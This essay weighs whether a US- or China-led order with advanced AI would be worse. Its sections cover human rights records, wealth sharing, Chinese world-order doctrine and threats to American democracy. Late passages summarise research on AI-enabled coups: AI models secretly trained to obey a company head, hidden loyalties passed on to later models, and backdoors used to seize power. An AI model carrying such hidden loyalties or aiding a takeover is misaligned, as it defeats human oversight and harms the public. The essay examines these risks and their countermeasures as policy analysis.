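Both governments have committed so many abuses that people can reach almost any verdict by choosing their examples. One commenter on LessWrong tried to avoid this by judging governments on two numbers that are hard to manipulate: the imprisonment rate, as a measure of repression at home, and the number of people they kill in foreign wars. The commenter argued that both were very high under the worst regimes of the 20th century, and that the United States now does worse than China on both.

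Imprisonment rates are a poor measure of repression. Another commenter pointed out that Taiwan imprisons 236 people per 100,000 and Japan only 36, though hardly anyone thinks Taiwan is six times as repressive. The rate for Asian Americans is about 72, less than half of China's, so the high American average may partly reflect differences between populations. The first commenter later agreed that the rate was a weaker sign of repression than it had seemed, unless it was extremely high.

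The two measures would also leave out the Chinese government's deadliest act, because few of the victims were prisoners and none died in a foreign war. Between 1959 and 1961, the party's farm policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, more than have died in all of America's wars since 1949.

The first commenter still thought war deaths were a good measure. Another participant estimated that China's wars had killed roughly 400,000 to 670,000 people and America's about twice as many. The first commenter replied with much higher figures for America: 2.5 to 4 million deaths in Korea, 1.5 to 3 million in Vietnam, and 1 to 4 million in the wars that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks.

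Much of this disagreement comes from the Korean War. The low Chinese total can't include most of the civilians who died there, whereas the high American one does. Both countries fought in that war, so a fair count would divide those deaths between them or leave them out. America's wars have killed many more people under either method. Without Korea, the American total would be between 2.5 and 7 million, while most estimates for China would be in the tens of thousands.

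Some of those deaths are hard to blame on the United States, though. It entered the Korean War after North Korea invaded the South with Mao's approval, and South Korea is now a rich democracy. Insurgents and militias killed many of the Iraqis who died after 2003, although the American invasion made those killings possible.

As Panickssery's critics objected, China may have kept the peace only because it lacked the power to fight far away. The participant who gave the lower death tolls argued that any judgment of a country's willingness to fight must account for its means, its allies and the sanctions it might face. Chinese officials once summed up their foreign policy as hiding their strength and biding their time.

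How reassuring China's restraint is depends on how tempting war has been. Suppose we start with even odds that a state would dominate others if it could, and that a benign state would keep the peace for decades with a probability of 0.95. If war held so little temptation that a domineering state would have kept the peace with a probability of 0.8, decades of peace lower the chance that the state is domineering only from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%. If war was tempting enough to reduce that probability to 0.2, the chance falls to about 17%.

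War probably wasn't very tempting for China for most of the period since 1979. One commenter argued that even a purely selfish government might have kept the peace, because China was growing rich through trade. But some of China's restraint is harder to explain as weakness. It spends about 1.7% of its national income on the armed forces, half the American share, although it could afford more. It has also settled most of its land borders by compromise, often accepting less than half of the disputed territory from much weaker neighbours. These facts are stronger evidence of restraint than the absence of distant wars, because China could have chosen otherwise.

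### Who would share the gains?

If AI did most of the world's work, it could make everyone rich or only its owners. About 800 million people in China have escaped extreme poverty since the late 1970s, when its average income was well below that of sub-Saharan Africa. The Communist Party deserves some credit, since India was richer than China in the 1970s and has fallen far behind. But part of the improvement came from the party abandoning its own disastrous policies, and Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast under other systems. Most of the gains came from growth, so they provide little evidence that the party is good at redistribution.

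In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, the commenter sammyboiz predicted that a Communist government would share AI's benefits more fairly. The commenter argued that American productivity has risen for 50 years but most of the gains have gone to the very rich, whereas China keeps its capitalists under control. The commenter also thought fair distribution was at least a hundred times as important as free speech.

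There is some evidence that China would share the gains from AI more equally than the US would. The richest 1% of Americans own about 30% of the country's household wealth and the poorer half about 2.5%, and some 27 million people have no health insurance. In 2021 Xi launched a "common prosperity" campaign to reduce inequality, and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) to social causes. Chinese authorities have also recently publicised court rulings against companies that dismissed workers to replace them with AI.

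Wagner replied that Xi did seem to believe in equality and in better lives for ordinary people, but that his treatment of Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong was a bad sign in someone who might control humanity's future. He also noted that sammyboiz had assumed that China is socialist.

Pensions offer some evidence of how each government might support people if AI did all the work, because pensioners have already stopped working. Older people in the Chinese countryside typically receive a state pension of about 200 yuan a month, or less than $30. The average retired American worker receives about $2,000. Americans earn roughly six times as much per person, so the American pension is still about ten times as large relative to income. China pays retired city workers far more than farmers, and retired officials even more. Xi has warned against "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy.

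Pensions also illustrate the main reply to sammyboiz. Workers can go on strike, and governments need their taxes, so rulers have a reason to keep them reasonably content even without elections. If machines did all the work, people would lose this leverage and might have only their votes left. American pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians of both parties are afraid to cut their benefits. Children can't vote, and Congress let a 2021 expansion of a tax credit for families lapse. One official measure of child poverty fell to 5.2% in 2021, when the expansion was in effect, and rose to 12.4% in 2022.

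Oil states are a rough preview, since their governments also receive a large income without needing much of the population to work. Norway, a democracy, saves its oil money in a public fund. Qatar is generous to its citizens but doesn't let them choose their rulers, and the foreigners who make up about nine in ten residents receive much less. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich while most people stayed poor. Without elections, the people's share depends mostly on the ruler's character, so a China-led order might turn out like Qatar or Equatorial Guinea.

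Votes would protect people only while the government obeyed election results, and they would not protect foreigners. Whichever country won, most of the world would depend on its generosity. The United States gave more foreign aid than any other country for decades, but Freedom House reports that the US abruptly cancelled most of its aid programmes in 2025.

The difference in ordinary comfort might still be small. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, 1% of its output would equal everything people earn today, so even a stingy government could abolish poverty. Its use of the other 99% would matter more for the long run, and people would need to be able to argue about it. This is a reason to doubt that fair distribution is worth a hundred times as much as free speech.

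### What past conduct can predict

The Communist Party has abandoned most of Maoism within one lifetime, and the United States has changed greatly too. A Black child born in Mississippi in 1949 grew up under legal segregation and was 16 when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act. A forecast based on either country's conduct in 1960 would have been badly wrong by 2000. The American freedom score has fallen by 12 points since 2005. At that pace it would take 120 years to fall to China's present level, but only 24 at last year's pace.

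A government's record also reflects what others allowed it to do. American presidents have had to deal with courts, elections and a free press, while Chinese leaders have had to deal with foreign powers and the risk of unrest. Some of the most useful evidence therefore comes from places where a government already had overwhelming power over the population.

The United States had such power over Japan after 1945. It imposed a democratic constitution, ended the occupation in 1952 and left a country that could elect its own leaders. It was also the only nuclear power until 1949 and did not use its bombs to conquer the Soviet Union. Neither case is a perfect test, because Washington wanted Japan as an ally against communism, and in mid-1946 it had only about nine bombs while the Soviet army was still huge. The US government tried to keep prisoners beyond the reach of American courts at Guantánamo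 Bay, where it held about 780 men from 2002 onwards and never charged most of them.

China has had overwhelming power over Xinjiang and Tibet, and has tried to remake both. Its defenders can reply that it regards these regions as its own territory and might treat foreign countries differently, but a government that dominated the world might come to regard everywhere as its own. The fairest American comparison may therefore be the treatment of Native Americans in the 19th century, when the United States drove whole peoples from their land and later took children from their families to boarding schools. The United States ended these policies long before AI, under pressure that a government with total control could have ignored.

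How long each government's mistakes last also matters for the long run. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, and in 1988 it apologised and paid $20,000 to each survivor. Legal segregation lasted for generations before a mass movement helped to end it. China's one-child policy lasted for 35 years, partly because its critics had so little freedom to oppose it, and the Chinese Communist Party still denies any wrongdoing in Xinjiang. Neither government has been quick to admit its mistakes, but Americans have been much freer to pressure their government to do so.

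## What world order do Chinese leaders and strategists want?

China's conduct so far may reflect the limits of its power, so what its leaders write about the future is some guide to what they would do with more power. In public, Xi promises a world in which every state chooses its own political system and none dominates, while inside the party, officials describe liberal democracy as a danger to their rule. These positions are compatible, because if no state interfered in another's politics, none would interfere with the party's rule. Scholars disagree about whether a much stronger party would still be content with such a world.

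### A promise to governments

Xi calls the order he wants "a community with a shared future for mankind". His predecessor, Hu Jintao, used the phrase in 2012, and Xi made it the centre of his foreign policy. In Geneva in January 2017, he described a world of lasting peace, common security, shared prosperity, openness between civilisations and a clean environment. China added the phrase to its constitution in 2018.

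Almost any government could accept these aims. Chinese officials are more specific about sovereignty. In a 2023 white paper, the government denied wanting to replace one system or civilisation with another, and rejected the claim that an "iron law" makes rising powers seek hegemony. The same year, Xi launched a Global Civilization Initiative, under which countries should not impose their values or models on each other. He counts democracy and freedom among humanity's "common values" but leaves each country to decide what they mean. A government that jails its critics can therefore claim to honour freedom as it defines it, and dismiss foreign criticism as interference.

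Xi's promise also leaves open what happens when a strong state and a weak one disagree. At a regional meeting in Hanoi in 2010, the foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, reportedly told his South-East Asian counterparts that China was a big country and theirs were small, and that this was just a fact. In 2015 Xi said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, which several of those countries also claim. By 2018 China had put missiles there, which it called defensive.

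### Equal rights to AI

Xi applied the same principles to AI in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Under the initiative, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. Companies that sell AI abroad should obey local laws, nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's politics, and humans should always stay in control. The initiative also condemns exclusive groups and technological monopolies, an obvious reference to American limits on chip exports.

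China followed this with a 13-point action plan in July 2025. Neither text is binding, but the plan is more practical. It makes proposals on data centres, shared data, open-source software, safety testing and help for poorer countries, and gives the United Nations a central role.

That month China also proposed a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which described the body as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. But the members promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind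 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

Xi told the conference that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation rather than a solo. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or fewer than one per million people. He also objected to stretching the concept of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Yet Xi's own concept of national security, introduced in 2014, covers culture and ideology and puts the party's hold on power first.

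These proposals place few limits on what a government may do to its own citizens. The 2023 initiative supports privacy, but it opposes only the illegal collection of personal data, and each government decides what is illegal. The proposals also don't explain what a country should do if it pulls far ahead in AI. A country that is behind gives up little by promising everyone equal rights to the technology, but China would have much more to lose by keeping that promise if it were ahead.

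### Talks with Washington

Xi has also asked the United States to help keep AI under human control. After he visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, while Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording.

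The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi again called for coordination on safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

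The main result was an understanding about war. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted a human involved in every major military operation. No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. Trump said he and Xi had also agreed on the need for minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

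In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing. The new understanding covers more but is easier to deny. It would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors can't count AI systems as they count missiles, a problem that Rendall and colleagues discuss. Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the warning channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

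Xi has asked for more cooperation than Trump has, but we can't infer much from this about how Xi would behave if China led. Countries that are behind often want rules that slow down the country in front, and on 16 November the US tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Xi may also be sincere, because a party that tries to control every army unit, newspaper and large company has good reason to fear machines it can't control.

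### What the party tells its own officials

In April 2013, a few months after Xi took over, the party's General Office secretly warned officials about seven trends, including the promotion of constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society and a free press. The warning, now usually called Document No. 9, describes independent courts and competitive elections as part of an attempt to undermine the party's leadership. A Chinese court later imprisoned the journalist Gao Yu for leaking the document, which is strong evidence that it is genuine.

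Document No. 9 objects to "universal values" because the term implies that Western values apply to everyone. Xi's "common values" sound similar, but they don't give a foreigner or a Chinese dissident any standard by which to judge the party. Document No. 9 is about China and doesn't propose abolishing elections in other countries, but it blames foreign governments and organisations for much of the danger it describes. If party leaders believe that liberal ideas abroad threaten their rule, they have a reason to weaken liberalism there.

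Xi sounded more ambitious in a speech to senior officials in January 2013, part of which the party published six years later. He said capitalism would eventually die out and that China should build a better system and prepare for a future in which it would have "the dominant position". This could be a plan for world leadership, or the sort of thing communist leaders have always said to keep up morale. Xi also told the officials that the Soviet Union had collapsed partly because its party lost the battle of ideas, so he may have been more worried about their loyalty than about foreign countries.

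Chinese officials describe American dominance as a danger in itself. In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the foreign ministry accused Washington of overthrowing governments, exploiting the dollar's central role and using export controls to hold back competitors. Two weeks later, Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. Many of the ministry's examples, including coups and invasions, are real. *Baquan*, the Chinese word for hegemony, suggests bullying as well as leadership, so a Chinese leader can sincerely promise never to seek it and still expect other countries to defer to China.

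### All under heaven

Some Chinese scholars have written more openly about what should follow American dominance. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, bases his answer on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", an ancient term for the known world and the political order that ought to unite it. In *The Tianxia System* (2005) and *All under Heaven* (2016), he argued that no existing institution looks after the world as a whole. At the United Nations, for example, each state bargains for itself. Zhao therefore thinks the world itself has failed, in the way that individual states can fail.

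Zhao's model is the Zhou dynasty, which began about 3,000 years ago. The Zhou were a small people who had defeated a much larger kingdom and couldn't hold it by force alone, so they had to offer the other tribes an order worth joining. Zhao concludes that a good world order has no outsiders, and therefore no permanent enemies and no heathens to convert. Economists usually call a change an improvement if one country gains and nobody loses. Zhao proposes a stricter standard, "Confucian improvement", under which one country may gain only if the others gain too. A state that grew enormously rich from AI while everyone else stood still would not meet it.

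Zhao insists that this order would belong to the world and not to China. The political scientist William Callahan argued in 2008 that it would revive the hierarchy of imperial China. Ge Zhaoguang, a historian in Shanghai, has objected that the historical *tianxia* had Chinese people at the centre and "barbarians" at the edge, and that emperors often maintained it by force. An order without outsiders would also leave dissidents nowhere to flee. Zhao doubts that elections reveal what people really want, and in a 2006 article he sympathetically described the view that an elite should decide for them.

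Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University, expects states to go on competing. His theory, "moral realism", draws on Xunzi, a philosopher of the third century BC, who distinguished humane authority, hegemony and tyranny. A tyrant relies on force. A hegemon keeps its promises to its allies but treats others as it likes. A humane authority follows the rules it sets for others, and people accept its leadership willingly. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan argued that a rising state overtakes a stronger one by having better leaders and a better reputation. He wants China to combine liberal values with Confucian ones and to win support by becoming a society that foreigners admire.

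Neither thinker seems to have much direct influence on policy. Xi likes to quote old sayings about *tianxia*, but his government defends the sovereign state, which Zhao wants to move beyond. Yan, one of China's best-known experts on international relations, has long urged the government to form alliances, but it still mostly refuses. Wang Huning, a former professor who joined the party's top committee in 2017, has had far more power. He is widely credited with helping to write the slogans of three Chinese leaders, but has published almost nothing under his own name since entering politics.

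In a less comforting 2019 essay, the law professor Jiang Shigong argued that history has always been a contest between empires, and that sovereign states have existed only inside an order that some empire maintained. He described the present order, which Britain and the United States built, as a first "world empire" in decline, and asked what would replace it. Jiang once worked in Beijing's liaison office in Hong Kong, so he has been closer to government than Zhao. The party has not adopted his theory, but his essay shows that some educated Chinese people think someone has to rule the world.

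### Three readings of the evidence

American scholars have studied many of the same Chinese texts and reached very different conclusions. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan examined about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They focused on whether Chinese leaders used three expressions to announce a contest for world leadership: "struggle", "the East is rising and the West is declining", and "no intention to replace the United States". "Struggle", for instance, can mean a campaign against corruption as well as a fight with America.

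Kang and his co-authors concluded that China's aims are limited and have changed little over time. In their view, the Communist Party mainly cares about its own survival, its borders, foreign trade, and territory such as Taiwan and Tibet. Their large sample guards against selecting only the most alarming quotations, but the party was happy for foreigners to read most of it. A government that planned to replace the United States would probably deny it in public, so such denials are weak evidence of China's aims.

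Rush Doshi tried to get around this problem in *The Long Game* (2021). He collected party documents, speeches to diplomats and officials' memoirs, some of them from bookshops in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and compared them with what China did. He found that China's strategy changed whenever its leaders revised their estimate of American power. After the Soviet collapse, China tried to blunt American influence without attracting attention. After the 2008 financial crisis, it began to build its own influence in Asia, and after the Brexit vote and Trump's election in 2016, it became more ambitious worldwide. Doshi expects it to seek dominance in Asia and looser leadership over much of the developing world.

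Doshi's best evidence is the advice to "hide your strength and bide your time". Chinese officials sometimes translate it as "keep a low profile", which sounds more modest. But in 1992 Deng Xiaoping said that China needed to keep a low profile for some years before it could become a real political force. In 2009 Hu told Chinese diplomats to stay modest but also to "actively accomplish something". The leaders seem to have meant China to hold back only while it was weak. Even so, states usually do more abroad when they can, and this pattern doesn't show where China would stop. After publishing the book, Doshi worked on China policy in the Biden White House, where he had the chance to act on its conclusions.

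Jessica Chen Weiss took a middle position in her 2019 essay *A World Safe for Autocracy?*. She argued that the party was making life easier for other autocrats, mostly to protect itself, but was not trying to spread its system or destroy democracy everywhere. It lends autocrats money, sells them equipment, defends them at the UN and shows that a country can grow rich without elections. Her essay relied more on China's conduct than on any large collection of texts.

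Weiss's reading fits the evidence best. It explains both why the party promises to leave other political systems alone and why it punishes criticism abroad. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government acting out of fear may keep expanding until it no longer feels threatened. Kang and his co-authors could therefore be right about China's present aims even if Doshi is right that those aims would grow.

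### Does China try to convert anyone?

Those who consider a Chinese conquest unlikely often cite Henry Kissinger. In *On China* (2011), he wrote that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, whereas China "does not proselytize" and doesn't claim that its institutions suit other countries. A good deal of evidence supports this. China has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has about 700 overseas bases and dozens of treaty allies. China lends to both democracies and dictatorships, and rarely asks them to change their constitutions. In 2017 Xi told foreign politicians that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it.

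Kissinger described a real tendency in Chinese history, but not a fixed trait, because China has tried to convert people before. The Ming dynasty occupied Vietnam from 1407 to 1427, destroyed many Vietnamese books and made people adopt Chinese dress and rituals. Under Mao, the CCP printed his sayings in dozens of languages and called for revolution in poor countries. Xi's restraint has exceptions too. In 2022 a leadership school opened in Tanzania with CCP money to train members of the ruling parties of six African countries. Axios reported that Chinese teachers there recommended putting the ruling party above the government and the courts.

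Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so Chinese officials would say that taking it would not be foreign expansion. But fewer than one in ten people in Taiwan tell pollsters that they want unification now or later. In white papers in 1993 and 2000, Beijing promised not to send troops or administrators to the island after unification, but it left that promise out of a new white paper in 2022. That August, China's ambassador to France, Lu Shaye, said that the Taiwanese would need re-education. Beijing's position on Taiwan shows how the party might treat people whom it regards as Chinese and who disagree with it, though it doesn't imply a claim to Japan or Brazil.

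China also tries to control speech outside its borders. In 2018 its aviation regulator told dozens of foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a country, and most complied. The next year, the manager of an American basketball team posted a message supporting protesters in Hong Kong. Chinese state television stopped showing the league's games and said that challenges to national sovereignty were "not within the scope of freedom of speech". In 2020 Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of 14 complaints, including one about hostile coverage in the Australian press. Hong Kong's security law is also written to cover offences that foreigners commit abroad.

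The party mostly wants foreigners to keep quiet about certain subjects, and none of these actions was an attempt to make them communist. Silence is a smaller demand than asking people to change their beliefs, and most people outside China could meet it without noticing. But the subjects include any facts that would help Chinese people judge their government, and the party decides what else to include.

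Surveillance exports are the best-documented way China affects how other countries are governed. The political scientist Steven Feldstein found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, and American companies to 32. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja and three colleagues, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, above all in years of unrest. The paper found no such bias in American AI exports. The purchases of Chinese technology also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions.

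Those governments might have become more repressive even without the cameras, and bought them because they already planned to crack down. Chinese companies also want to make money, and many buyers care mainly about crime. But an exporter can do harm without trying to spread its political system. If Chinese firms sell the same tools to anyone who asks, unpopular rulers gain the most, since popular ones have less need to watch their citizens.

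America's history is the main reason to doubt that China's restraint would last. The United States was the world's largest economy by 1895, but it had a long tradition of avoiding foreign quarrels. In 1898 it went to war with Spain, took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, and annexed Hawaii. It then fought Filipinos who wanted independence, in a war that led to perhaps 200,000 civilian deaths, many from disease.

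American history doesn't show that every country turns to conquest as it grows rich. West Germany and Japan grew rich after 1945 without returning to conquest, though American troops were there to protect and watch them. China's present leaders have also had more means to expand than Americans had in 1895, and have used only some of them. Still, American opinion changed within a few years once victory looked easy, and a decisive lead in AI could make victory far easier than it was in 1898.

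### Foreigners under an unconstrained China

If China kept its promises after gaining such a lead, most people outside it would keep their languages, religions and governments. Korea's kings, for example, sent tribute to the Chinese emperor for centuries and acknowledged his higher rank, but they mostly governed as they pleased. Kang argued in earlier work that this arrangement kept the peace between China and Korea for long periods. For many people, such an arrangement would be much better than occupation by a power that wanted to remake their society.

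But the promises protect governments rather than citizens, so people's lives would depend heavily on where they lived. Norwegians might keep holding elections as long as they gave no prizes to Chinese dissidents. Belarusians could expect no help against their ruler, who would have the best surveillance tools available. Exiles from China would be in the most danger, because no country could safely shelter them. AI surveillance would also let the party target ordinary people as well as famous athletes and large companies.

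Other countries would probably lose their equal right to AI too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the holder of a decisive advantage could stop every rival AI programme by threats or force. Even a party with no wish to rule foreigners would be tempted to do this, since a foreign superintelligence might be the only thing left that could overthrow it. It would then have to inspect the world's data centres and chip factories indefinitely. Other governments could still set their own taxes and school curricula, but Beijing would control the technology their wealth and defence depended on. An American government in that position would face the same temptation.

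An order based on respect for sovereignty might preserve more variety in the long run than conquest by people who wanted everyone to live alike. Two hundred countries could keep trying different laws and customs, and some might make moral discoveries that the party never would. But sovereignty protects only states that already exist. A colony on Mars or a society of digital minds would have a government for Beijing to respect only if Beijing first allowed it to have one. In Geneva, Xi called outer space a new frontier for cooperation but did not say who would own it.

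## Would a US-led order stay democratic?

Most arguments for an American lead in AI rest on the fact that the United States is a democracy. This matters to people elsewhere only if American leaders would use their lead to protect self-government abroad, and they have lately said little about doing so. A superintelligence under American control could also threaten democracy in the United States, and if that democracy didn't survive, these arguments would fail for Americans too.

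### What American leaders want to win

On 23 July 2025 the White House released *Winning the Race*, its AI plan. According to Asia Times, the plan begins by declaring a race for "global dominance" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards. In the preamble, quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House's summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, promises prosperity and security for Americans and urges other countries to adopt American models, chips and standards. It lists free speech and "American values" among the things AI should protect, but does not mention democracy.

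Vice-President JD Vance came closer to a democratic argument in Paris in February 2025. He told foreign leaders that the United States led in AI and meant to stay ahead. He also warned them against relying on technology from authoritarian governments and promised that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. Three months later, Trump said in Riyadh that Western interventionists had been wrong to lecture the Middle East on how to govern itself. On the same trip, he agreed to large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where voters cannot replace their rulers.

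A country that wanted to spread democracy would sometimes have to act against its own interests, accepting an elected government that bought Chinese chips and pressuring a friendly king who bought American ones. A country that wanted dominance would do the opposite. Anthropic makes the democratic case, arguing that elected governments should set the rules for AI. Trump's case is mostly about dominance, and his remarks in Riyadh resemble Xi's promise to let every government choose its own political system.

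Wanting to dominate other countries is different from wanting to rule one's own without elections, though, so the statements are better evidence about how an American order would treat foreigners than about whether Americans would keep their freedom. American attempts to spread democracy have also sometimes gone badly, as in Iraq.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits their companies to four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", but nobody can enforce it in court. A constitution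 also limits what the people in control may do. The four layers are meant to keep AI under the companies' control, and none of them limits what a president may do with the technology. An outside auditor might still discover that a company's head had trained a model to secretly obey him, if the auditor knew to look.

At the same event, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If he is right, it matters a great deal who within the United States would win.

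### From victory abroad to power at home

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that an American project to build superintelligence would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. For the sake of argument, they accepted the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. The main one is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The technology would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack the project before it was finished. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

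If the United States builds such a system and keeps it under control, someone will have to give it orders. Katzke and Futerman expect that to be a company, the leader of a government project, or some part of the national security establishment. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat any police force, state militia or rebellious army unit in America, so the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China. Judges could still rule against them and voters could still reject them, but nobody could make them obey, so democracy would last only as long as they wanted it to.

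Katzke and Futerman think racing makes this more likely, because the project would have to be fast and secret. Congress and the public would have little chance to decide who should control the system or what it should refuse to do. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt anyone could work out how to do this properly during a race. It may not be possible at all, in which case the best remaining outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

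The original Manhattan Project is a mildly reassuring precedent. Although it was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission the following year, and no president has used the bomb to stay in office. But nuclear weapons are nearly useless for governing a country, whereas a president could use a superintelligence to read senators' messages, arrest judges, and run federal agencies if the civil servants walked out.

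The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually, because courts and legislatures would have time to adapt and several companies would probably have systems of similar strength. But China would also be less dangerous in that case, since other countries could keep up with it. So anyone who fears a Chinese victory because superintelligence would give the winner overwhelming power has the same reason to fear what an American victory would do to American democracy. The United States still has an advantage because it has elections and independent courts that might survive, and China does not.

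Katzke and Futerman also deny that either country has to race. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other country holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

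This result depends on both countries expecting a lone winner to gain little. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. People who expect an American victory to secure freedom for everyone will value it at something like 12. Those who expect it to put a few Americans in charge of everyone else should value it much lower, unless they expect to be among those few.

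### Who could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to take over a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its models loyal to him. Those models would pass on this loyalty when they helped train later ones, which he could then sell to the army. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design new weapons. An elected leader could also use AI to weaken the courts and the opposition step by step, without needing military force.

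The first of these routes would remove a protection that mattered in the United States after the 2020 election, when officials resisted Trump's attempt to overturn his defeat. Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there, and Raffensperger refused. Senior officials at the Justice Department threatened to resign, and Vice-President Mike Pence would not reject the electoral votes. Nearly all of them were Republicans, and most owed their jobs to Trump. An AI system built to follow the president's instructions might have done what he asked.

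Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* disagreed about whether a company could carry out such a plan. One commenter, mako yass, thought it would need a team of capable researchers who were all willing to do something plainly illegal, trusted one another not to cut anyone out at the last moment, and never told anyone. He or she found it more plausible that a chief executive would act alone through a secret backdoor. In reply, sanyer said that the researchers could be AIs, and that military commanders might insist on AI that never disobeyed them because they did not trust it to make its own decisions.

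Simple arithmetic supports both of them. If each conspirator has an independent 10% chance of giving the plan away, fifty people have a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of keeping the secret, while five people have a 59% chance. A conspiracy that needs fifty engineers today is therefore very likely to fail, but it could well succeed once AI does the work of forty-five of them.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. These precautions would be much easier to take before a crisis than during one. They also need cooperation from the governments and companies whose power they would limit.

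### How well the checks are working

In the same thread, Erich Grunewald argued that the United States has more people who could prevent a seizure of power. Voters, courts, journalists and non-profit organisations might influence a government project or stop someone from using an early AGI to take control. Outsiders would also be more likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions. The commenter ProgramCrafter objected that leading laboratories in both countries publish so little that they are equally opaque. But leaks, lawsuits and congressional hearings can reveal things that American companies don't publish.

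Thane Ruthenis thought this faith in American institutions was out of date. He thought earlier administrations might have kept behaving democratically even with a superintelligence, because large bureaucracies tend to keep doing what they did before. The second Trump administration seemed to him much more willing to test the limits of what it could do. Several of the checks have come under pressure in the eighteen months since then.

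Elections have held up best among US democratic institutions. On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). Republicans lost the House even though Texas had redrawn its districts the year before, at Trump's urging, to help them win more seats. Trump said he was "absolutely willing to accept those results" (International Business Times, *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms*, 2026). From January, Democrats will be able to block his bills, investigate his administration and hold up his appointments (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). This is strong evidence that American voters can still punish a government, and Chinese citizens have no equivalent way to do so.

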